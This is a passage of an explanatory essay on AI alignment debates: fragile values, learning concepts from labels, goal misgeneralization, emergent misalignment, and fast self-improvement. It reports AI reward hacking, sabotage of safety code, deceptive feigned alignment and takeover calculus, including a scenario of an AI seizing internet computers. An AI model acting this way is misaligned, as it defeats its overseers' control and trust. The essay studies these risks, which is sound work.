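Leaving out autonomy is a small change to the program but a huge change to how it judges outcomes. Writers on fragility often switch between these two measures of error. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) quotes Yudkowsky, who thought that if someone began to mutate a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value that an AI created with it would fall off rapidly. That is plausible for changes to the bytes, since one wrong character can make a program useless. It doesn't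 follow that a machine whose judgments of outcomes are all slightly off will do badly.

But the guarantee holds only if the error is small for every outcome the AI could bring about. A machine might judge familiar situations almost perfectly but badly misjudge unfamiliar ones, and a strong optimizer will search for whatever it rates highest, including outcomes no human has ever seen.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted that a machine would make the kinds of mistakes Yudkowsky describes. She thought that leaving consciousness out of a machine's values was like describing a human face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A modern machine-learning system learns from examples rather than a written description, and though the faces it makes may be slightly wrong, most still look very much like faces. If a machine learned values in the same way, the future it considered good might fall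 short of the best one and still be a wonderful place to live.

This comparison is limited because a system asked for a face usually produces a typical one, while an optimizer looks for the most extreme one. A commenter asked what picture a classifier would consider the most catlike, and quoted researchers who had tried optimizing images to make artificial neurons respond strongly and got noise and meaningless patterns instead of recognizable objects. Image generators have since produced more convincing faces, but this difference remains. Grace's comparison is reassuring about a machine that does ordinary good things in ordinary ways, but much less so about one that rearranges the world to get the highest possible score.

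Grace also thought the argument relied on an AI taking over suddenly and making its values permanent. If AI instead gained influence gradually while people could still modify it, the outcome would depend on whether they corrected its faults faster than its influence grew. Corporations and political movements already pursue aims that differ from most people's, and law and social pressure restrain them. She considered the balance between these forces an empirical question that nobody had analyzed much. A LessWrong reader made a similar point about the phone number analogy, saying that dictating a number one digit at a time, with someone there to point out mistakes, is far more reliable than trying to remember it all at once.

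### Other people's values

Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. On ordinary days, people who laugh more are probably having a better time. But a search for the most laughter possible might end with a gas or a brain stimulator, and knowing that someone was laughing as much as physics allows would reveal little about how well her life was going. Similarly, a slightly wrong utility function may agree with the right one in familiar cases but be unrelated to it at the extreme. On this argument, the slightly wrong optimum should be worth no more on average than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing.

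He doesn't consider this airtight, because it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down. It also sets no limit on how small the difference can be, so it seems to apply to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss that had no connection to reality, which are two of the futures Yudkowsky thought had lost all their value. If his friends still held these views after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them as something like paperclip maximizers.

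People with very similar values can differ just as badly when those values are taken to the extreme. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian mainly wants no suffering. They may give money to the same charities, but the first would fill the universe with bliss while the second might prefer it empty. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure could disagree about which pleasure to maximize. Taken far enough, the argument means that a person can trust only her present self with the future, since reading a book might change her values slightly.

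Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people's values would converge if they knew more and thought longer. Hanson, in his complaint about AI worries, raises the same difficulty across time, since future humans may also have values very unlike those of people now. Carlsmith still expects that many humans with total power would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, a small difference in values doesn't always ruin the future. This doesn't show that AI is safe, because humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings that an AI lacks. But anyone who relies on the fragility of value has to explain how large a difference would ruin the future.

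People with different values have been able to live together partly because of laws, checks and the fact that nobody could control everyone else. Carlsmith therefore thinks that much of the danger lies in the balance of power. But several powerful AIs might be no better than one if one wants staples, another wants thumbtacks and humans are too weak to bargain with either. A commenter replied that adding powerful beings with different values isn't always bad for those already there. If it were, population growth would be bad for everyone alive today. He allowed that AIs that were warlike, or that naturally allied against humans, could be an exception.

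### A poor future and a dead population

In a separate analysis, Carlsmith asked what fragility implies about whether an AI would try to take over. He argued that fragility is most clearly relevant to predicting what the world would be like after a takeover, and matters much less to whether one happens if taking over is easy. An AI that expected a world run by humans to contain 99 percent of everything it wanted might still take control for the last 1 percent. Even an AI with exactly the right values might take control because it believed it would govern well, unless those values included a strong objection to seizing power.

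Fragility matters more if an attempt could fail. Let $T$ be the value that an AI places on successful takeover, $F$ on a failed attempt and $H$ on leaving humans in charge. If it cares only about these results, it has reason to try when its probability of success $p$ satisfies

$$p\,T+(1-p)\,F>H$$

Suppose an AI values successfully taking control at 100 and failing at 0. If it values a future run by humans at 99, it needs a better than 99 percent chance of success to justify trying. If it expects humans to create a world it values at only 1, any chance above 1 percent is enough. An AI with slightly different values could therefore become hostile, because it would dislike what humans did with the universe as much as they would dislike what it did.

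People could reduce that motive by promising AIs a share of what the AIs want, provided the AIs had reason to believe the promise. An AI might also refuse to lie or kill to win, or care mainly about tasks that will end long before anyone reshapes the galaxy. None of these requires an AI to have exactly human values.

A future of little worth is also a different disaster from human extinction, although people call both "doom". If a machine kept everyone alive in Yudkowsky's endless best moment, he would count the future as lost even though nobody had died. Conversely, humanity might die out and leave descendants or machines that loved, explored and enjoyed their lives in ways he would recognize as good. *Value is Fragile* is about the worth of the future. To conclude that everyone would die, one also needs reasons to think that an AI would use the resources people need to live, and that people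 couldn't stop it.

If an AI cared even a little about humans, humanity could lose nearly everything it might have built without anyone dying. Suppose an AI divides the resources of the reachable universe between paperclips and people. It values each at the square root of its share but gives people only a tenth of the weight. The best division by its own standards gives people about 1 percent, which is vastly more than they have now. If the value of each instead rises in direct proportion to its share, the AI gives people nothing. A small amount of kindness therefore protects people only if the AI's other desires become less urgent as they are satisfied.

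One reader of *On the fragility of values* suggested aiming for a "boringly safe" AI that would understand enough ethics not to harm people but not enough to make their world much better. Such an AI would fall well short of Yudkowsky's hopes for a Friendly AI. But if people kept the power to change it, they could go on improving the future themselves.

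## Teaching a machine a concept from labeled examples

Someone who can't write down what she values may still recognize it when she sees it. She could show a machine thousands of cases, each marked good or bad, and let it work out the rule. Yudkowsky's main argument against this plan came out of a quarrel with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had published a version of the plan.

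### The quarrel with Hibbard

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) thought that any laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots would be ambiguous, and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines an emotion instead, "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a more intelligent machine, as the source of its rewards. He saw a danger that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he preferred the model of a mother, who attends most to the child who needs her.

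In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it he quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether the recognizer would treat a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. If so, and the machine were powerful enough, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

Hibbard (2006) objected on a public mailing list that machines will read human expressions better than people do by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky shouldn't assume one that fails at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained more sharply that Yudkowsky's AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

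Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an idea that Hibbard had replaced in 2004. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* had dropped the hard-wiring. The machine would keep learning what humans and their happiness look like, and the people it currently recognized would reward it by agreeing with its judgments. It would also learn how to act, and its reward for that would be human happiness as it currently understood it.

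Yudkowsky (2006) answered that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with classifying them. Any program can tell a photograph of a smile from a picture of a smiley face, because the pixels differ. But neither picture shows which one the program's owner wants to count as happiness, so that information has to come from somewhere else. A bigger machine with the same examples could make the same mistake: "You cannot throw computing power at this problem." He thought Hibbard's 2004 version had the same flaw, since the machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Good job!" as people who agreed with it.

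Hibbard replied that people classify things similarly enough to understand one another, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the human consensus, under which a molecular smiley face is very clearly not a human. He accepted one correction, that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human". He also said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Yudkowsky added a footnote to the chapter, mentioning the 2004 design and directing readers to Hibbard's reply.

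The charge of contradiction fails because a machine can detect a difference that doesn't affect its reward. Hibbard's point about consensus is much stronger. Companies now train language models partly on human ratings, which is close to what he proposed in 2004, and the models usually classify ordinary cases as people would. But the ratings cover only cases that someone has looked at, and training on them rewards whatever looks right to the rater.

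Yudkowsky turned his side of the exchange into an essay, *Magical Categories*, in August 2008. The title refers to words such as "happiness" or "good" when people assume that using such a word is enough to specify an AI's design. The essay makes three claims that need to be considered separately: labeled examples don't determine how to classify cases outside them, the boundaries of human categories depend on human values, and a machine with a perfect concept of a smile would still have the wrong goal.

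### Counting the concepts that fit

A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. Each can be black or white, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. If a concept is any rule that accepts some images and rejects the others, the number of possible concepts is

$$2^{\left(2^{65536}\right)}$$

Suppose, in a much smaller case, that the only facts about a photograph are whether it shows a tank, whether the sky is cloudy and whether there is snow. There are then 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 kinds of photograph and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 concepts. A trainer labels five of the eight kinds.

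| Photograph | Trainer's label | Rule: "shows a tank" | Rule: "shows a tank or clouds" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tank, cloudy, snow | yes | yes | yes |
| Tank, cloudy, no snow | yes | yes | yes |
| Tank, sunny, snow | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, sunny, snow | no | no | no |
| No tank, sunny, no snow | no | no | no |
| Tank, sunny, no snow | none | yes | yes |
| No tank, cloudy, snow | none | no | yes |
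| No tank, cloudy, no snow | none | no | yes |

A concept that fits the five labels can include or exclude each of the other three photographs, so 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 concepts remain. For each unlabeled photograph, four of these concepts include it and four exclude it. With $n$ yes-or-no attributes and $m$ different labeled objects, $2^{2^n-m}$ concepts remain, and they split evenly on each unlabeled object.

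Most people would still guess that the trainer was looking for tanks, but they are relying on something besides the labels, such as a preference for short rules or some knowledge of what armies care about. In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same examples. A learner without any inductive bias would have no basis for classifying a kind of photograph it hadn't seen labeled.

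Yudkowsky had described a similar case earlier that year in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, where a learner tries to predict good days for tennis. Sky, temperature, humidity and wind give 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 possible concepts. If the learner considers only rules that fix some of these attributes and ignore the rest, only 109 concepts remain. With forty attributes, the restricted learner might need only 64 examples, while one that considered every concept would need more than a trillion. But the restricted learner can never learn "play if it's sunny or warm", because its format can't express that rule.

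Nobody in the dispute denies the arithmetic. It shows that a learner must have a bias, but not whether that bias will favor the concept the teacher intended.

### The tank classifier

Without the third photograph in the table, the tank in sunshine and snow, every tank in the training set appears under clouds, and "is cloudy" fits all the labels as well as "shows a tank" does. The two concepts are also equally simple, so a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to pick one over the other.

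*Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. They had kept back another 100 photographs, and the network classified all of them correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Testing on the held-back photographs hadn't revealed this, because they had the same flaw.

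Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found a source for the story and that it might not be true. Gwern Branwen spent years looking for one and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the story probably never happened. He collected versions in which the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network relied on clouds, shadows or film processing. His search mostly led back to a version that the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992.

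The rumor probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk on training a network to detect tanks. In 2013 he told Yudkowsky by email that, about half a century earlier, he had stood up at the talk and suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on detecting tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Their method removed differences in overall brightness, and they reported no such failure. The Army liked the work enough to classify the final reports, which would have left nothing public to contradict the rumor.

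Some classifiers really have learned the wrong feature. Thomas Dietterich's group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and their classifier did surprisingly well by using the bubbles, which changed from day to day. Other examples are weaker than people remember. Researchers deliberately trained the network that supposedly told wolves from dogs by detecting snow badly, to see whether people would notice. Branwen also cites a 2011 comparison of image collections in which a car recognizer's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent when it moved from one collection to another, a serious loss, though the recognizer had plainly learned something about cars.

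So the parable exaggerates, since complete failure like the one it describes seems to be rare, especially now that networks train on millions of images from many cameras and places. Branwen worries more about machines with the wrong goal, because collecting more representative data doesn't correct a goal.

### Smiles, deaths and perfect concepts

In Yudkowsky's view, Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile because he was thinking about what he wanted an AI to produce. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. People draw a category's boundary differently depending on their purpose, and they don't notice themselves doing it.

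His other example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine that had seen every living and dead person in ancient Greece could not infer the answer. No ancient Greek had been in her condition, so the considerations people debated in her case had never affected how anyone labeled the living and the dead.

This was a strong argument against learning values from photographs of faces, but it is weaker against learning from text, because people have written down the relevant considerations, including many arguments about Schiavo. When someone commenting on the essay in 2024 asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, the model classified them as Hibbard would have. That does not show whether a model would pursue the categories it can describe. And when people disagree about a new case, even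 a complete collection of their writing would contain only the disagreement, so somebody still has to decide whose judgment the machine should extend, or how it should combine different people's judgments.

The essay's last claim applies even if Hibbard's machine learned to accept exactly the expressions he would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was strong enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. A commenter pointed out that the smiles it could earn early on would be trivial compared with the number it could get later, so its main reason to behave well would be to stop its programmers from interfering. That might include telling them that it had understood the morality behind their lessons.

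Branwen lists several cases in which designers rewarded a poor stand-in for what they wanted, and the system earned the reward without doing the job. In one simulation, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack bricks and rewarded it for raising the underside of a brick. It learned to knock the brick over, which put the underside higher. Another arm learned from a model of human judgments, much as Hibbard had suggested in 2004. It placed itself between the camera and its target, where it looked as if it had reached the target. (Animals do this too. Dolphins that got rewards for removing trash from their tank learned to manufacture trash.)

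These cases show that a machine can succeed by its own measure and still produce nothing of value to the people who built it, as Yudkowsky feared in his example about smiles. They don't test the prediction that a machine would behave well until it became powerful, because both arms misbehaved in front of the researchers as soon as they learned how.

### Two goals that look the same in training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the clearest early test of the cloudy-day problem in a system that acts. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent still jumped over obstacles well,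 so it had learned the skills the game required, but it had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in only about 2 percent of the training levels, the agent mostly learned to go for the coin. Like the photograph of a tank in sunshine, those levels showed a case in which the two rules disagree. This counts against the view that training is hopeless whenever several goals fit the training examples. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, while someone training a general assistant has to guess which goals to separate.

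Networks can also rely on patterns that no trainer would guess. Researchers have known since 2013 that changing an image by an amount too small for people to see can make a network misclassify it with great confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that these errors arise partly from patterns that people don't use but that do help to tell cats from dogs. Until then, the errors had seemed to be a sign that networks had learned nonsense. The researchers altered pictures slightly, so that a network might classify a picture of a dog as a cat, and labeled each picture with the network's classification. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63 percent of unaltered test images correctly, in a set with ten categories.

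That fits Yudkowsky's warning quite well. The network labeled nearly every ordinary picture as its trainers would, but by different criteria, and an adversary could find pictures for which the two sets of criteria gave different labels.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In those experiments, a system learned the wrong rule for one task. Since 2025, researchers have found that training a language model on one task can change its behavior in almost every context, which the essays didn't anticipate.

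In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to code, and a judge model rated about 20 percent of its answers as misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, for example, or recommended dangerous drugs to someone who was bored. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 percent. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. By the time *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026, the researchers had seen rates as high as 50 percent in some models.

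In one control, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. The broad misbehavior disappeared. The code was the same in both cases, but in one the assistant was harming a user who trusted it, and in the other it was helping a teacher. What the model learned from the examples depended on what kind of assistant would have written those answers.

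MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect in training closer to how companies train models. They gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the broader misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated.

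A model that learned only the narrowest lesson from examples of bad code would write bad code and otherwise behave as before. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models misbehave more generally instead. They found that a model can learn just the narrow lesson when training also penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, it learns general misbehavior, which fits the training examples better and holds up better under small changes to the network. They also reported that experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

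This is an inductive bias toward a broad and rather human idea of a bad character, which would be hard to call alien. The effect is also not always permanent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in the network corresponding to a "toxic persona", and showed that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model's earlier behavior. The encouraging reading is that good behavior in a few areas should also spread. But if experts can't predict how far a lesson will spread, a company can't tell from its training examples alone what it has taught the model.

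### What the number of concepts is evidence for

Each of these learners arrived at one generalization out of an astronomical number of possibilities, and most of those generalizations make some sense to people. Some critics conclude that the number of possibilities was never informative.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes this case against a later use of the argument. In a report on scheming, in which an AI feigns agreement with its makers while pursuing its own plans, Carlsmith had considered the argument that AIs are likely to scheme because schemers can have a huge variety of goals, whereas other AIs must have one of relatively few. Belrose and Pope reply that this misuses the principle of indifference by treating every possible goal as equally likely. The same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything, since far more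 networks memorize their training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples.

The principle of indifference says to treat all possibilities alike, which has no meaning until someone has said what the possibilities are. This defect is well known, and *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates it with a line drawn at random across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3 if its two ends are picked at random, 1/2 if its distance from the center is picked at random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is.

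The table of tanks shows that the number of remaining concepts matters little once a learner prefers some of them to others. Eight concepts remained after the five labels. Suppose the learner gives "shows a tank" a weight of 20, "shows a tank or clouds" a weight of 4, and each of the other six a weight of 1, for a total of 30. The photograph with clouds and snow but no tank fits "shows a tank or clouds" and three of the odd concepts, and these four have a combined weight of 7. The learner therefore gives the photograph a 7/30, or 23 percent, chance of being a positive example. With equal weights, the chance would have been 50 percent.

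Yudkowsky's essay is less vulnerable to this objection than its critics suggest. He used the count to show, correctly, that examples alone can't determine which concept a machine learns, and that the result depends on its inductive bias. He never said that a machine would pick a concept at random. But he plainly expected the bias to be unhelpful, and the count gave him no reason to expect that. His comparison with chess has aged badly. He asked why nobody makes a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves, as if the idea were absurd. A reader who returned to the essay 16 years later pointed out that language models trained on records of games now play chess, and that the leading chess program, Stockfish, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. Another commenter said that this undermines the essay's main point, because Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic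 about what networks tend to learn.

Critics of Belrose and Pope have answered that someone who knew only that a network had room to memorize everything should have given that outcome a substantial probability, and that researchers took years to find designs and training methods that work as well as today's. They also argue that networks' ability to generalize well about cats doesn't establish that they generalize well about motives. Others have noted that the more careful versions of the argument weigh goals by complexity instead of simply counting them.

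Belrose replied that if the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever else one believes, and that "no evidence" fairly describes a negligible amount. *counting arguments in ai safety* takes a position between them, that ignorance about an AI's goals justifies uncertainty about them but not confidence in doom. That seems right. Arguing for confidence in either direction requires studying what training produces, as in the experiments on insecure code.

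### Concepts that many learners find

A more hopeful view is that the structure of the world makes some concepts more natural than others. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Most of the detail in any physical system has no effect on things far away. The little that does can be summarized briefly, just as temperature and pressure summarize the motion of a gas's countless molecules. Wentworth's hypothesis is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that human words such as "tree" mostly refer to them.

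In later work with David Lorell he gave conditions for such a summary. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be different parts of a system and $\Lambda$ the summary. The parts should tell one nothing more about each other once one knows $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid\Lambda)$$

$\Lambda$ should also be possible to work out from the rest of the system if any one part is missing. For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and two people each watch a different 1,000 tosses. Once that figure is known, one person's tosses provide no further information about the other's. Each person can usually estimate the figure to within 3 percentage points from their own tosses, so the two will nearly agree despite having seen none of the same tosses.

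If the hypothesis is true, the enormous number of possible concepts matters very little, because people and machines would both choose from the same short list, and a few examples would be enough to identify the right one. A child who already knows about animals can learn "dog" from a handful of dogs because that knowledge has already ruled out most of the alternatives. A learner with 256 plausible concepts left needs about eight labels if each one halves the list.

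*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. Language models represent a text as a list of numbers, and the paper describes a method that learns to translate one model's numbers into another's without ever seeing the same text in both forms. This would be impossible unless the models arranged their concepts in similar ways. However, the models had learned from similar human writing, so the similarity may come more from the writers than from the world. A separate reason for caution is that several networks can share a useful pattern that no human shares, as with the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

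*Magical Categories* contains an early answer to Wentworth. Yudkowsky used the term "unnatural category" for the judgment that a molecular smiley face doesn't count, because the category's boundary depends on people's complicated values and not on any division in the world. Wentworth could reply that people's values are mostly about things they have concepts for, such as friends, pain and promises. If those concepts are natural, a machine will have them too, and a trainer only needs to convey how people weigh them against one another. That would make the task much smaller, but nothing would lead the machine to an arbitrary set of weights on its own.

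Even if every concept is natural, a machine may also learn the wrong one because two natural concepts can be very similar. Suppose a person labels 1,000 statements true or false and gets 20 of them wrong. "What is true" fits 980 of her labels, but "what this person believes" fits all 1,000, and it is also a natural concept for a machine that has learned about people. More labels from her won't help, because she will make the same kinds of mistakes. In CoinRun, the researchers could separate the coin from the end of the level because they knew where the coin was. Here, the two concepts differ only on the statements she mislabeled, and her labels for those all fit the wrong concept.

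## Fast self-improvement and the debate with Robin Hanson

If a machine has learned what its teacher believes instead of what is true, she can correct her labels and retrain it, provided she finds out in time. People can repair an incomplete instruction or a distorted value in the same way, as long as the machine is too weak to stop them. So a lot depends on how much more capable it becomes while they look for the fault and repair it. If that takes six months, a machine whose capability doubles every four years becomes about 9 percent more capable, while one whose capability doubles every month becomes 64 times as capable.

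In December 2008 Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI would probably go "FOOM", meaning that it would pull far ahead of everything else in existence within weeks or hours. He and Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias for most of that November and December. Hanson thought there was a less than 1 percent chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

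According to Hanson, he and Yudkowsky agreed on much else. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. They saw two feasible routes to it, writing an AI directly and copying a human brain into software (emulation). Hanson thought emulation would probably come first, and Yudkowsky thought the opposite.

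### Improving the thing that does the improving

The basic idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky added an account of why nothing like it had happened before. Natural selection builds brains that don't redesign natural selection, and people invent tools and sciences with a brain that has hardly changed since before farming. Occasionally an invention does alter the process that produced it, as sex did for evolution and writing did for human thought, and he believed that everything then moved faster. An AI that could rewrite its own code would alter that process all the time, because each improvement would also improve whatever makes the next one, which is called recursive self-improvement.

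In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky uses bonds to explain why one such improvement isn't enough. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If he spends the interest, his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his holding grows by 4 percent a year and is worth about $711,000 after fifty years. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, resembles the single bond when it optimizes itself, because it gets faster once and repeating the process brings no further gain.

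The same post has a more dramatic example. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months, and the researchers who design them are themselves software running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The second also takes 18 months of the researchers' own time, but they now think twice as fast, so only nine months pass on the calendar. The total time for all the doublings, including the first, is finite:

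$$18+9+4.5+2.25+\cdots=36\ \text{months}$$

Physical limits would stop this well before the end of the third year. Yudkowsky said that it wasn't a realistic forecast and that it left out the most interesting possibility, that researchers could become smarter as well as faster. He wanted to show how differently the same rate of research plays out once its products speed up the researchers. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers got computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling might take 17 months instead of 18.

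Hanson replied that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that factors can strengthen one another in a loop without growth accelerating. The bond example supports this point, since a loop with very low returns makes almost no difference for decades.

### Fermi's reactor

To show how sharply a loop's behavior can change, Yudkowsky described the first artificial chain reaction in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. If $k$ is below 1, a single neutron leads to a limited total over all generations:

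$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

When $k$ is 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.9994 it is about 1,667. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with $k$ at 0.9994 has faded to a quarter of 1 percent of its starting strength, and one with $k$ at 1.0006 has grown about 400-fold. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006. Its intensity doubled every two minutes, and he let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a factor of 16,384.

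Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile's chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Someone who reasoned only that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have had a terrible surprise. Yudkowsky suspected that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, beyond which each improvement triggers at least one more.

Yudkowsky (2013) explained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the factor alone doesn't determine the speed. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in the pile came late, from the further breakdown of the fragments, and without them $k$ would have been 0.9946. The reaction had to wait for these late neutrons, which gave Fermi time to control it. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement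 would grow much more slowly than one that only has to edit its software.

Tyrrell, a reader of the reactor post, thought the story supported Hanson's position better than Yudkowsky's. Fermi had a tested theory that predicted exactly what would happen at layer 57, and Hanson was the one claiming to have an established theory. Tyrrell thought Yudkowsky was more like someone warning Fermi that his theory might be wrong. Another reader answered that Hanson had only fitted a rough trend to a few historical events. Both criticisms seem fair, since neither man could calculate $k$ for AI. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2013, when he wrote that people don't understand thinking well enough to make predictions like Fermi's.

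### The evidence from human brains

Yudkowsky expected a high factor mainly because of human evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large as expected. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that about five million years of fairly constant selection had produced this without steeply diminishing returns: the steps toward human intelligence didn't each take ten times as long as the one before. If blind search could make such progress, an AI that understood its own design should do better.

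Hardware could give an AI another advantage. The hominid brain grew about fivefold over those five million years, whereas an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to finish its planned improvements. In his scenario, it breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement applies to far more machines.

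He also doubted that many small minds could do the work of a large one, since four chimpanzees can't do what one human can. A thousand scientists who have to explain their ideas to each other in words might accomplish much less than one mind that has read everything they have read.

The evolutionary record is suggestive, but it comes from one lineage, and only a lineage that reached human intelligence can ask how hard it was to get there. Conditions may have favored bigger brains for a while and then stopped doing so. It's also unclear how well a problem's difficulty for natural selection predicts its difficulty for engineers, who can easily build some things evolution never produced but struggle to build some that it did.

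### Whether growth must fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky didn't think he could predict the course of self-improvement in numbers, but he expected it either to peter out quickly or to go FOOM. He thought only a precisely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow, and he compared that narrow range to a keyhole. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions isn't entitled to rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can know a target is small without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go.

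A simple model suggests that the target is larger than he thought. Let $y$ be the AI's capability, and suppose it improves at a rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=c\,y^{p}$$

where $c$ sets the overall speed and $p$ measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. If $p$ is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, like the researchers living on their own chips. If $p$ is exactly 1, it grows exponentially, like the reinvested bonds. If $p$ is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing forever but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. With $p$ at one half, $c$ at 1 per year and a starting capability of 1, for example, the AI reaches 4 after two years, 36 after ten and 121 after twenty. That is neither a flat line nor an explosion, and no fine tuning is necessary, because every value of $p$ in that range gives growth of the same general kind.

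Another commenter made the related point that the growth rate in the exponential case can be any number, so the equation doesn't determine whether a takeoff is slow or fast. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his belief that a mind running at computer speed would have a very large $c$. That belief is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from recursion.

### Hanson's alternative

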